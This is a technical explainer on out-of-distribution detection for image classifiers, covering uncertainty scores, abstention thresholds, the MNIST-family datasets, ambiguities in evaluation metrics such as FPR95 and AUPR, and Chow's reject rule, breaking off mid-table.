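# Out-of-distribution detection by abstention thresholds: testing whether a classifier refuses inputs from unseen datasets

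## The refusal rule, the uncertainty scores and the datasets

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying inputs that come from a different source than a model's training data. Most research on it uses image classifiers, which are neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. For example, a network trained to classify handwritten digits has ten outputs, one per digit. If it is given a picture of a shoe, it will label the shoe as a digit, sometimes with high confidence. It can avoid this mistake only if its designers let it refuse, which means giving no label.

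A classifier that can refuse inputs usually computes an uncertainty score for each one, which is higher when the input looks less safe to classify. It refuses the input when the score exceeds a threshold. A common test is to train the classifier on one dataset and count how many images it refuses from another. Images from the training source are in-distribution (ID), and images from elsewhere are out-of-distribution (OOD). The count depends on the network and on the tester's choice of score, threshold and second dataset.

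### From an image to a label or a refusal

A digit image in the standard format is a grid of 28 by 28 grey values, so the network receives 784 numbers. These pass through a series of layers, and the second-to-last layer produces a list of numbers known as features, a compressed description of the image. The last layer turns the features into one real number per class, the logit. Write zₖ for the logit of class k. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

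p(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The results are positive and add up to one. An ordinary classifier stops here and outputs the class with the largest p(k). A classifier with a refusal rule first computes the score s(x) of the image x and compares it with the threshold t:

refuse x if s(x) > t; otherwise output the class with the largest p(k).

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), presents the rule as a second classifier, on top of the first, that labels each input "in-distribution" (ID) or "out-of-distribution". The network and a formula determine the score, but someone has to set the threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) describes setting it on ID validation images, which come from the training source but were not used to train the network.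 *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) also uses ID data, setting the threshold so that a high fraction of those inputs pass. Some papers reverse the sign of the score, so that high values mean "familiar" and the rule refuses low ones. This changes only the direction of the inequality, but it is easy to miss when comparing papers.

### Scores from a single network

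The simplest score is one minus the largest softmax probability:

s(x) = 1 − maxₖ p(k)

Suppose a three-class network gives one image the logits (4, 1, 0) and another the logits (1, 0.8, 0.5). Softmax turns the first into the probabilities (0.936, 0.047, 0.017) and the second into (0.412, 0.338, 0.250). The uncertainty score is one minus the largest probability, which gives 0.064 for the first image and 0.588 for the second. With a threshold of 0.3, the classifier labels the first image and refuses the second.

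Entropy uses the whole list of probabilities and not only the largest:

H(p) = −Σₖ p(k) log p(k)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. The confident output above has an entropy of 0.27 nats and the hesitant one 1.08 nats. The maximum for three classes is log 3, about 1.10 nats, which occurs when the network gives all three the same probability. The two scores usually rank a pair of images in the same order of uncertainty, but not always. For example, the outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same largest probability, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04 nats. A threshold chosen for one score cannot be used for the other because their scales differ.

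Both scores work from the softmax probabilities, and softmax discards something. It responds only to the differences between logits, so (4, 1, 0) and (14, 11, 10) give identical probabilities. The energy score of Liu and colleagues keeps the overall level:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Their general version includes a temperature parameter, set to 1 here. Larger logits give lower energy, which Liu and colleagues associate with familiar images, so the rule refuses an input when its energy is high. The confident output has an energy of −4.07 and the hesitant one −1.89. Adding ten to every logit of the confident output would lower its energy to −14.07 without changing its softmax probabilities. Liu and colleagues show that energy can distinguish images with similar softmax probabilities, using a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. One CIFAR-10 image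 and one photograph of a house number received top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

The example works because the logarithm of the largest softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. On ID images the largest logit tends to be high and the energy low, so the two partly cancel in the sum, and the softmax score loses a signal that the energy retains. Liu and colleagues also argue that energy tracks how probable an input is under the training data, because training lowers the energy of training images. This argument is less secure, because the ordinary training loss does not change when the same number is added to every logit of an image, and so does not determine the overall level of the energy. Networks often do give familiar images lower energy, but the loss does not guarantee it.

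A different family of scores ignores the output probabilities and measures distance among the features. The best-known version, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), uses the Mahalanobis distance, a distance that takes account of how widely the data spread in each direction. Let h(x) be the feature list of image x, μₖ the average feature list of the training images in class k, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the training features vary around their class averages. The score, in its basic form, is the squared distance to the nearest class average:

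s(x) = minₖ (h(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μₖ)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features hardly vary. The formula assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud in feature space and that all the clouds have the same shape. According to *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022), the shape is shared because single classes often have too few examples to estimate a separate matrix. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes a variant that first scales every feature list to length one, so that the score no longer depends on the overall size of the features. Raina and Schmah do not assume bell-shaped clouds and use the plain distance from an image's logits to those of its k-th nearest training image.

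Distance from the training data can identify unfamiliar inputs even when the network gives them a high class probability. An image of a shoe may fall deep inside the region that the network assigns to the digit 8, and so get a high probability of being an 8, yet be far from every 8 in the training set.

### Several models, and two kinds of uncertainty

A digit classifier may split its output evenly between 4 and 9 for two reasons. The handwritten digit may be halfway between the two, in which case more training data would not help. Or the network may have had too little relevant training data to tell which digit it is. The first is an example of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity or noise in the data. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. A shoe shown to a digit classifier ought to produce epistemic uncertainty, so a score that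 isolated it would seem ideal for refusing foreign inputs. Valdenegro-Toro calls model uncertainty "the premier method" for the task.

One network's probabilities cannot separate the two. Several networks might. The standard approach trains an ensemble, a group of networks with the same task and different random starting points, or else draws many samples from a single network. Monte Carlo dropout does the latter by switching off random units at test time, so that every pass through the network uses a slightly different model. Suppose N models give the probability lists p₁ to p_N, and let p̄ be their average. Then:

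- total uncertainty = H(p̄), the entropy of the average prediction, also called predictive entropy;
- aleatoric part = (1/N) Σₙ H(pₙ), the average of the separate entropies;
- epistemic part = total − aleatoric.

The epistemic part is the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of model, which is how much one would learn about the label by finding out which model produced it. It is never negative. If two models both predict (0.5, 0.5), the total uncertainty is log 2, or 0.69 nats, and all of it is aleatoric because the models give the same probabilities. If one predicts (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the average prediction and the total uncertainty are the same as before, but all of the uncertainty is epistemic because each model's own prediction is certain. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) used this quantity to choose which example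 a human should label next, on the reasoning that the best choice is the one on which plausible models disagree most.

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, warn that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention, not a property of the data, because the same variability can count as aleatoric under one choice of model and features and as epistemic under another. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists more specific problems, including that mutual information does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance, and uses a split based on variances instead.

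A further difficulty is that the two parts cannot vary freely when the number of models is finite, as Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*. Suppose there are five models and two classes. Four models give the first class a probability of 100%, and the fifth gives it 90%. The formulas return an aleatoric part of 0.065 nats and an epistemic part of only 0.033, even though all the doubt comes from one model that differs from the rest, which seems epistemic. Their proof for two classes implies that no other set of five two-class predictions with the same total entropy would give a larger epistemic part. When models are highly confident, the aleatoric part has to be the larger one. This constraint applies only where the aleatoric part is at most log 2 divided by N, the number of models, so the affected region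 shrinks as the ensemble grows.

The same paper tests the consequences on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by holding out the last three classes of each dataset and treating them as OOD. As network size increased from 4 million to 41 million parameters, the epistemic share of the total fell to about 20%. The aleatoric score often detected the held-out classes better than the epistemic score did. So the argument for using mutual information on foreign inputs does not establish which score will work. Mutual information can also fail because five networks with the same architecture and training images may agree about a foreign input. If all five confidently classify a shoe as an 8, total entropy and mutual information are both close to zero.

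### Training an extra class for refusals

One could add an eleventh class, "none of these", and train the network to use it, instead of deriving a score from a classifier trained only on digits. Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021) do this for a classifier with K ordinary classes in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*. They train on the ID images together with a large set of outlier images, all labelled K + 1. Most of the outliers belong to none of the K classes. The loss is the average of −log p(correct class) over the ID images plus the average of −log p(K + 1) over the outliers.

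Thresholding an uncertainty score such as entropy works with a classifier trained without outliers, whereas the extra class needs examples of what to refuse. Valdenegro-Toro argues that such examples can never be representative, because there are endlessly many things that are not digits, and recommends the method only when the foreign inputs are known in advance. An older objection is that the extra class may capture only the outliers that lie in one direction of feature space.

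Thulasidasan and colleagues answer by testing on datasets that differ from their training outliers, and the results partly support them. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, their network could refuse 95% of house-number photographs while wrongly refusing about 2% of CIFAR-10 images. When the unseen images came from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, refusing 95% of them meant also refusing about 40% (±12 points) of the CIFAR-10 images. *TIE* (2025) trains a "garbage class" jointly with a generator network on smaller images, and keeps accuracy above 99% on MNIST and above 92% on FashionMNIST.

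A classifier with an extra class also needs a threshold. Thulasidasan and colleagues refuse an image when the probability of class K + 1 reaches a chosen value, and they note that this value must reflect how much risk is acceptable in the application. In effect, p(K + 1) is another uncertainty score, which the network learns from examples.

### Four datasets in one format

MNIST, published in 1998, contains handwritten digits. FashionMNIST shows shirts, bags, shoes and other items sold by the clothing retailer Zalando. KMNIST, short for Kuzushiji-MNIST, contains handwritten cursive hiragana, which Raina and Schmah, like some other researchers, mistakenly call kanji. EMNIST extends MNIST to handwritten letters. Some versions include digits, so the one that suits a test against MNIST is Letters, which has no digits and merges upper and lower case.

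| Dataset | What it shows | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10 | 60,000 training, 10,000 test |
| FashionMNIST | Clothing, shoes and bags | 10 | 60,000 training, 10,000 test |
| KMNIST | Cursive hiragana characters | 10 | 60,000 training, 10,000 test |
| EMNIST Letters | Handwritten Latin letters | 26 | about 145,000 in all |

The figure of 145,000 in the last row calls for caution. It comes from *A Novel Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection Approach for Spiking Neural Networks* (2022), but *EMNIST* (Cohen, Afshar and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the dataset, lists Letters in a table with 103,600 images. That table also gives Letters 37 classes, while the paper's text describes it as a 26-class set. A test described only as using "EMNIST" therefore leaves the number of classes and images unclear.

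All four datasets contain greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, which is largely why they are so often used together. A network built for one accepts the others without any change. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), for example, trains on FashionMNIST, uses that dataset's 10,000 test images as ID inputs and KMNIST's 10,000 as OOD inputs, and preprocesses both sets identically. The study of spiking networks (networks whose units communicate in brief pulses) trains on each of the four datasets in turn and tests against the other three. To add CIFAR-10, the same study first had to remove the colour from the photographs and shrink them. These steps vary from paper to paper, and *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a project to standardise OOD tests, names inconsistent preprocessing as one obstacle to fair comparison.

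Some incidental differences remain despite the shared format. MNIST and EMNIST both derive from handwriting forms collected by the US standards agency NIST, and Cohen and colleagues broadly followed the MNIST procedure of blurring the original character, cutting it out, centring it and reducing it to 28 by 28 pixels. But they changed the reduction step so that a character fills as much of the frame as possible. An EMNIST letter may therefore differ from an MNIST digit in its framing as well as in the character itself, and a detector could respond to either difference.

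Researchers label OOD datasets as near or far according to how closely they resemble the ID data, and near ones are expected to be harder to detect. For MNIST, papers disagree about which datasets are near. Yang and colleagues call a dataset near when only the meaning of the images changes, and far when the visual style clearly changes too. They count FashionMNIST as near because its backgrounds look like MNIST's, and they also count notMNIST, a set of letters in printed typefaces, as near. They count photographs and textures as far. Valdenegro-Toro, whose table draws on theirs, also lists notMNIST as near but lists FashionMNIST and KMNIST as far. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) counts a pair as near only if both meaning and style are similar, and a shoe and a digit share at most the style. EMNIST letters are the least disputed case. *Out-of-distribution Detection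 in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) identifies them as a challenging test for MNIST because both are handwriting. Since a "near-OOD" result for MNIST may refer to either letters or clothing, readers should check which dataset was used.

### Counting the refusals

With a network, a score, a threshold and a dataset pair in hand, an evaluator can count two kinds of mistake. The false refusal rate is the share of ID inputs that the classifier refuses, and the missed-OOD rate is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts and labels:

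F(t) = P(s(x) > t) for a random ID input x

M(t) = P(s(x) ≤ t) for a random OOD input x

As the threshold rises, F falls or stays the same, and M rises or stays the same. Each threshold gives one pair of rates, called its operating point. One rate is of very little use without the other, because a classifier can avoid missing any OOD input by refusing every input.

Coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier accepts. It is 1 − F(t) over ID inputs alone, and (1 − π)(1 − F(t)) + πM(t) over a mixture in which a fraction π of the inputs are OOD. Coverage over the mixture therefore depends on π, which the evaluator sets in a laboratory test by choosing how many images to take from each dataset.

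The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all operating points at once. It plots the share of OOD inputs refused, 1 − M(t), against the false refusal rate F(t) as the threshold runs through all its possible values. The area under the curve, AUROC, condenses it into one number, and that number has a direct interpretation. Let x be a random ID input and x′ a random OOD input. Then:

AUROC = P(s(x′) > s(x)) + ½ P(s(x′) = s(x))

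A score that is no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. When Valdenegro-Toro trained a network with Monte Carlo dropout on MNIST and tested it on FashionMNIST, predictive entropy reached an AUROC of 0.97. This means that a random clothing image had higher entropy than a random digit about 97% of the time. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it measures how well a score ranks inputs but not how many inputs a given classifier would refuse.

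FPR95 is the false positive rate at a fixed operating point, the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. It is the false refusal rate if OOD inputs are the positive class, and the missed-OOD rate if ID inputs are.

A score can be better on FPR95 but worse on AUROC. Liu and colleagues compared energy with the largest softmax probability, using CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, as the unseen one. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the softmax score let through 48% of the house numbers and energy 36%. But energy's AUROC was lower, at 91.0% compared with 91.9% for softmax. Energy did better at the one threshold that FPR95 measures and slightly worse on average over the whole curve.

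### Likely errors and foreign inputs

A digit classifier might refuse a badly written 4 because it would probably misread it as a 9, or refuse a picture of a shoe because no digit could be right. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, treated these as two related problems. In the first, all the inputs come from the same source as the training data, and the detector has to separate those the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong. In the second, the detector has to tell whether an input comes from that source or a different one.

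The largest softmax probability from one MNIST network separated correctly read digits from misread ones with an AUROC of 97%, but separated MNIST digits from notMNIST's printed letters with an AUROC of 85%. The network's average probabilities may explain the difference. It gave its predicted class an average probability of 86% on misread digits and 92% on the letters, so a threshold just high enough to refuse a typical misread digit would have accepted a typical letter.

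The distinction also affects how to interpret a false refusal rate. An OOD test counts every refused digit as a mistake, even the malformed 4 that the classifier would have mislabeled, whereas someone who wanted to avoid wrong labels would count that refusal as a success.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper also introduced the standard comparison method. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits it with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with reusing existing datasets as foreign inputs, at a time when related work often relied on poor or proprietary data. Hendrycks and Gimpel did not trust the softmax probability as a measure of confidence. Their MNIST network gave random noise an average top probability of 91%, but digits generally scored higher, so the AUROC against noise was 90%. Researchers still compare new scores with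 this softmax baseline. The original MNIST tests used notMNIST, Omniglot (characters from 50 alphabets), greyscale CIFAR-10 and noise, because FashionMNIST (2017), EMNIST (2017) and KMNIST (2018) did not exist yet.

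## Calculation: how one detector yields different figures

Testing a classifier on MNIST against KMNIST produces two lists of uncertainty scores, one for the digits and one for the hiragana characters. Every detection figure is calculated from these lists. The example in this section uses invented round numbers to show how much the figures can differ when the scores stay the same.

Suppose a digit classifier has scored 10,000 MNIST test images and 10,000 KMNIST test images. The evaluator tries four thresholds, from the highest (A) to the lowest (D).

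| Threshold | Digits refused (false refusals) | KMNIST images refused | KMNIST images missed | Balanced detection accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 (1%) | 5,000 (50%) | 5,000 (50%) | 74.5% | 0.94 |
| B | 500 (5%) | 8,000 (80%) | 2,000 (20%) | 87.5% | 0.94 |
| C | 1,000 (10%) | 9,000 (90%) | 1,000 (10%) | 90% | 0.94 |
| D | 2,500 (25%) | 9,500 (95%) | 500 (5%) | 85% | 0.94 |

Balanced detection accuracy is the average of the share of digits accepted and the share of KMNIST images refused. At threshold B it is (95% + 80%) / 2 = 87.5%. It measures only how well the classifier separates digits from KMNIST images, so an accepted 4 counts as a success even if the classifier misreads it as a 9.

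All four rows describe the same detector. An evaluator could truthfully report that it refuses either 50% or 95% of KMNIST images, but the higher figure comes with 2,400 more false refusals. A classifier that refused everything would score 100% on the KMNIST images, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as tossing a coin for each image. A refusal rate on the unseen dataset therefore can't be interpreted without the rate of false refusals.

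AUROC is the same in every row because the scores have not changed. The four rows narrow it to between 0.91 and 0.97, since the ROC curve could bend between their points. Joining the points with straight lines gives 0.941. Row B alone would narrow it only to between 0.76 and 0.99.

### Two figures called FPR95

FPR95 depends on which class is positive, and evaluators disagree about that. If ID inputs are positive, a true positive is a digit that the classifier accepts. At threshold B, the classifier accepts 95% of the digits and 20% of the KMNIST images, so FPR95 is 20%. If OOD inputs are positive, a true positive is a KMNIST image that the classifier refuses. At threshold D, the classifier refuses 95% of the KMNIST images and 25% of the digits, so FPR95 is 25%.

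Both conventions are in current use. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, 2026), *ProtoGCD* (2025) and the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) treat ID inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is a missed-OOD rate. *MorphSNN* (2026), a paper on spiking networks, defines FPR95 as the share of ID samples wrongly classified as OOD, which is a false refusal rate.

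*Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) reports that papers that cite one another switch between the two calculations without saying so. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023), Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund point out that the OpenOOD benchmark and the paper on the ViM detector use the name FPR95 for different metrics. They also found papers that never state which class is positive.

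Other metric names are ambiguous too. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) treats ID inputs as positive and measures the share of them refused at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. It calls this false negative rate FNR@95 and notes that earlier work called the same quantity FPR@95. Humblot-Renaux and her co-authors treat OOD inputs as positive, so their false negative rate is the share of OOD inputs missed. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) fixes the false refusal rate at N% and reports the share of OOD inputs caught at that rate.

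In *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019) study sentences typed to a dialogue system, and their written definition of FPR95 describes yet another quantity. They set the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs, then calculate the fraction of inputs flagged as OOD that are really ID. This divides by the number of refusals, whereas a false positive rate divides by the number of ID inputs. At threshold D, 2,500 of the 12,000 refusals are digits, which gives 20.8%. This may be a slip in the wording and not in their code, but a reader who followed the definition would compute a different number.

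| Definition | Threshold | What it counts | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95, ID positive (Hebbalaguppe and colleagues) | B | KMNIST images accepted, out of all KMNIST images | 20% |
| FPR95, OOD positive (*MorphSNN*) | D | Digits refused, out of all digits | 25% |
| FNR@95 (*No True State-of-the-Art?*) | D | Digits refused, out of all digits | 25% |
| True positive rate at 5% false positives (*DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*) | B | KMNIST images refused, out of all KMNIST images | 80% |
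| FPR95 as worded by Gangal and colleagues | D | Digits refused, out of all refusals | 20.8% |

The choice of convention can change which detector scores better. Suppose a second invented detector refuses 61%, 90% and 99% of the KMNIST images at false refusal rates of 5%, 10% and 25%. Joining its points with straight lines again gives an AUROC of 0.941. Its FPR95 is 39% with ID inputs positive, worse than the first detector's 20%, but about 18% with OOD inputs positive, better than the first detector's 25%. A table that mixed the two conventions could therefore rank either detector first.

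### FPR95 depends on a threshold

Papers often describe FPR95, like AUROC, as a measure that needs no threshold. *What Information Matters?* (Wang, Qiu and Huang, 2026) calls AUROC, the area under the precision-recall curve and FPR95 all "independent of the threshold". *Text Meets Topology* (2025) describes the three in much the same way.

FPR95 is an error rate at one threshold, which is set by requiring the classifier to accept 95% of ID inputs. Nobody has to enter a score value by hand, but the result depends heavily on the percentage chosen. With ID inputs (here, digits) counted as positive, requiring the classifier to accept 90% of them gives threshold C and a false positive rate of 10%. Requiring 95% gives B and 20%, and requiring 99% gives A and 50%. Humblot-Renaux and her co-authors therefore class FPR95 as a fixed-threshold metric, and note that some papers use 80% instead of 95%.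 Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) also list it among the thresholded metrics in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark for agents trained by trial and error.

The two conventions require different data to set the threshold. Setting threshold B takes only digits, so a designer could do it before any foreign image arrived. Setting threshold D takes KMNIST images labelled as foreign, and a test against FashionMNIST would probably give a different threshold. An OOD-positive FPR95 therefore describes a threshold fitted to the dataset that the classifier is supposed never to have seen. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lists threshold selection among the differences between studies that make their reported results hard to compare.

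### When foreign images are rare

The example so far has used equal numbers of digits and KMNIST images. That ratio is unlikely in actual use, where foreign images might be one in a hundred or one in a million. Suppose the test set contains 9,900 digits and 100 KMNIST images, and the detector uses threshold B. It still refuses 5% of the digits (495 images) and 80% of the KMNIST images (80 images). Only 80 of its 575 refusals are right, or about 14%, compared with 8,000 of 8,500, or 94%, when the numbers were equal.

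This share is the precision of the refusals. If π is the fraction of inputs that are OOD, then in the notation of the previous section:

precision = π(1 − M) / (π(1 − M) + (1 − π)F)

where M is the missed-OOD rate and F the false refusal rate. Neither rate has changed, and only π has fallen, from 0.5 to 0.01.

Overall accuracy, the share of all images sorted correctly, instead rises from 87.5% to 94.9%, because most images are now digits and the detector accepts most of them. The rise doesn't show better detection, since a classifier that never refused anything would score 99%. The threshold with the highest overall accuracy also changes, from C when the two classes are equal in number to A when 1% of images are foreign. Even A, at 98.5%, scores lower than never refusing. Balanced accuracy avoids this by giving each class half the weight, whatever its size. The "detection error" that Hebbalaguppe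 and colleagues describe does the same, since it is the lowest misclassification probability when both classes are assumed equally likely. Among the four thresholds here, it would be 10%, at C.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) summarises precision over all thresholds. The curve plots precision against recall, the share of positive inputs that the detector catches. A simple estimate treats OOD inputs as positive, multiplies the precision at each threshold by the additional share of KMNIST images caught there, and adds up the results. Using the four thresholds and total refusal, the estimate is 0.93 for the equal mixture and 0.22 for the unequal one.

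| Figure | 10,000 digits, 10,000 KMNIST | 9,900 digits, 100 KMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| False refusal rate at B | 5% | 5% |
| Missed-OOD rate at B | 20% | 20% |
| Balanced detection accuracy at B | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Precision of refusals at B | 94% | 14% |
| Overall detection accuracy at B | 87.5% | 94.9% |
| AUPR, OOD positive (rough estimate) | 0.93 | 0.22 |

The first four figures stay put because each treats the two classes separately or compares one member of each. Both standard versions of FPR95 stay put for the same reason. The quantity that Gangal and colleagues put into words does not, and would rise from 20.8% to 96.3%. (A test with only 100 KMNIST images would also give noisier estimates of the missed-OOD rate and AUROC, which is a matter of sampling error and separate from the effect of the ratio.)

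An AUPR of 0.22 in the unequal mixture is well above the roughly 0.01 expected from a detector that orders images at random. Random ordering gives an AUPR close to the fraction of positive inputs, so the baseline is about 0.5 in the equal mixture. Mittag and colleagues keep the baseline at about 0.5 by pairing each anomalous score with a clean one.

AUPR also depends on which class is positive, and an imbalance between ID and OOD images raises one version and lowers the other. With the mixture reversed to 100 digits and 9,900 KMNIST images, 99.9% of the refusals at threshold B are right, but only 95 of the 2,075 accepted images are digits. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical-imaging benchmarks, reports this pattern in its own tests, where OOD images often greatly outnumber ID ones. This lowers the AUPR with ID as positive and raises the AUPR with OOD as positive. *OpenMIBOOD* therefore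 reports the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either value is low but still changes with the ratio of ID to OOD images.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) had the same problem when it compared detectors on subsets of ImageNet-21K, a very large collection of photographs. Smaller subsets typically gave a higher AUPR than larger ones, and the effect was strong enough that the paper calls its own AUPR results unsuitable for analysing the methods. ProtoGCD removes the ambiguity by stating that its ratio of ID to OOD samples is 1:1. Gangal and colleagues write that AUPR is insensitive to class imbalance and AUROC is not, but the reverse is true.

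### The case for AUROC

Many papers recommend AUPR over AUROC when one class is rare. Wang and colleagues warn that AUROC can be overly optimistic when there are few OOD inputs. In the unequal mixture, for example, the detector has an AUROC of 0.94, but at one threshold 86% of its refusals are mistakes.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that the usual recommendation is mistaken. Their paper is about two-class problems in general, of which separating ID from OOD inputs is one. They prove a pair of formulas that show where the measures differ. Take the score of every OOD input in turn as the threshold t, and let R(t) be the share of all inputs refused at that threshold. If no scores are tied, then:

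AUROC = 1 − average of F(t)

AUPR = 1 − (1 − π) × average of F(t) / R(t)

AUROC weights every false refusal rate equally. AUPR divides each rate by R(t), which is small when the threshold is high, so false refusals among the highest-scoring inputs count more. The fraction π appears only in the AUPR formula, both directly and inside R(t).

Suppose four images are ordered, from the highest uncertainty score to the lowest, as digit, KMNIST, digit, KMNIST. Only one of the four digit-KMNIST pairs is in the right order, so AUROC is 0.25. Swapping either the top two or the bottom two images corrects one more pair and raises AUROC to 0.5. The precision-based estimate starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.75 after the top swap, but only to 0.58 after the bottom one. McDermott and colleagues prove that, in general, correcting any neighbouring pair that is in the wrong order improves AUROC by the same amount,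 whereas AUPR improves more when the pair has higher scores.

Whether that preference is desirable depends on the use. It suits someone who will act only on the few most suspicious images and for whom false alarms are harmful. Where missing a foreign image is the more harmful mistake, McDermott and colleagues argue that corrections at low scores matter most, however rare foreign images are. They distinguish such applications from research that compares methods without knowing how harmful each error is, which thresholds will be used or how people will use the system. Such research has no reason to value one correction above another, and AUROC weights them all equally.

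This is a stronger objection to recommending AUPR than to the worry behind that recommendation. Someone who expects 1% of images to be foreign needs to know that most refusals will be wrong, and neither AUROC nor an AUPR of 0.93 from a test with equal numbers of familiar and foreign images will show this. Putting the expected π into the precision formula at the chosen threshold will. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) similarly describes the ROC curve as a complete, prevalence-independent summary that is useful for choosing an operating point once the penalty for each kind of error is known, but not for showing predictive values such as precision.

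AUROC is also practical because it uses only the order of the scores, so an evaluator can compare entropy, energy and distance scores without first choosing a threshold for each. Humblot-Renaux and her co-authors object that, for the same reason, AUROC ignores how far apart the ID and OOD scores are, and they propose the area under the threshold curve as a supplement.

Two detectors with equal AUROCs are not interchangeable once we know how bad each kind of mistake is. The two invented detectors both have an AUROC of 0.941. On the test with equal numbers of images, the second is better if missing one KMNIST image is as bad as refusing ten digits. At each detector's best listed threshold, the second's mistakes are then as bad as 3,500 false refusals, compared with 7,500 for the first. If refusing one digit is as bad as missing ten KMNIST images, the first is better, at 600 false refusals compared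 with 890. A researcher who doesn't know how bad either mistake is cannot choose this way, but can use AUROC to compare how well the two detectors rank the images.

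## Theory: the best refusal rule and what can be guaranteed

The best refusal rule can be calculated from how bad we judge each kind of mistake to be and how common an image is among OOD inputs compared with digits. A designer who has only digits can't measure that relative frequency, and so can guarantee a limit on false refusals but not on missed OOD inputs.

### Chow's rule, with and without foreign inputs

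Suppose at first that every input is a digit. A wrong label costs 1, a right label costs nothing, and a refusal costs c. Let r(x) be the probability that the classifier's label for image x is wrong. Labelling x then costs r(x) on average and refusing it costs c, so the cheaper policy is:

refuse x if r(x) > c.

This is Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If the softmax probabilities are accurate, r(x) is one minus the largest of them, which is the simplest of the uncertainty scores. With c = 0.1, the rule labels an image that scores 0.064 and refuses one that scores 0.588. The threshold needs no tuning because it equals the cost of a refusal. At a cost of 0.9 or more, a ten-class classifier should never refuse, since even a random guess among ten equally likely digits is wrong only 90% of the time.

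Now let a fraction π of the inputs be OOD, and let d be the cost of labelling one of them. Refusing an OOD input costs nothing. Write f_ID(x) and f_OOD(x) for the densities of the two sources, which describe how often each produces images like x. Each policy then contributes the following to the average cost:

label x: (1 − π) · f_ID(x) · r(x) + π · f_OOD(x) · d

refuse x: (1 − π) · f_ID(x) · c

Refusing is better when the cost of labelling is the larger of the two. Dividing both by (1 − π) · f_ID(x), and writing g(x) for the ratio f_OOD(x) / f_ID(x), gives:

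refuse x if r(x) + d · g(x) · π / (1 − π) > c.

An image that the ID source never produces has an infinite g(x), so the rule always refuses it. If π = 0, the second term vanishes, leaving Chow's rule. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) proves a slightly more general version that also allows a penalty for refusing an OOD input. For example, if a person has to look at every refused image, that penalty is also c, and d − c replaces d in the formula.

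If c = 0.1 and d = 1, the rule refuses an image with r = 0.02 when g(x) · π / (1 − π) exceeds 0.08. If 1% of inputs are foreign, g(x) must be above about 7.9, so images like this one must be roughly eight times as common among the foreign inputs as among the digits. If half the inputs are foreign, g(x) only has to exceed 0.08. In both cases, g(x) · π / (1 − π) is the odds that the image is foreign. Odds of 0.08 are a probability of 7.4%, so the rule refuses the image above that probability, whatever the value of π.

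Prevalence also affects which of two images looks more suspicious. Suppose an ambiguous image has r = 0.09 and g = 0.5, and a foreign-looking one has r = 0.01 and g = 3. When 1% of inputs are foreign, the left-hand side of the rule is 0.095 for the ambiguous image and 0.040 for the foreign-looking one. When half are foreign, the values are 0.59 and 3.01, so the order reverses. The best score therefore depends on prevalence, even though the AUROC of a fixed score does not.

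### Three definitions of the best rule

Costs are hard to specify in practice, partly because a wrong label and a refusal may not be measurable in the same units. Franc, Prusa and Paplham therefore define three "reject-option models", which differ in what the designer has to specify.

| Model | What the designer specifies | What the rule minimises | Needs π? |
|---|---|---|---|
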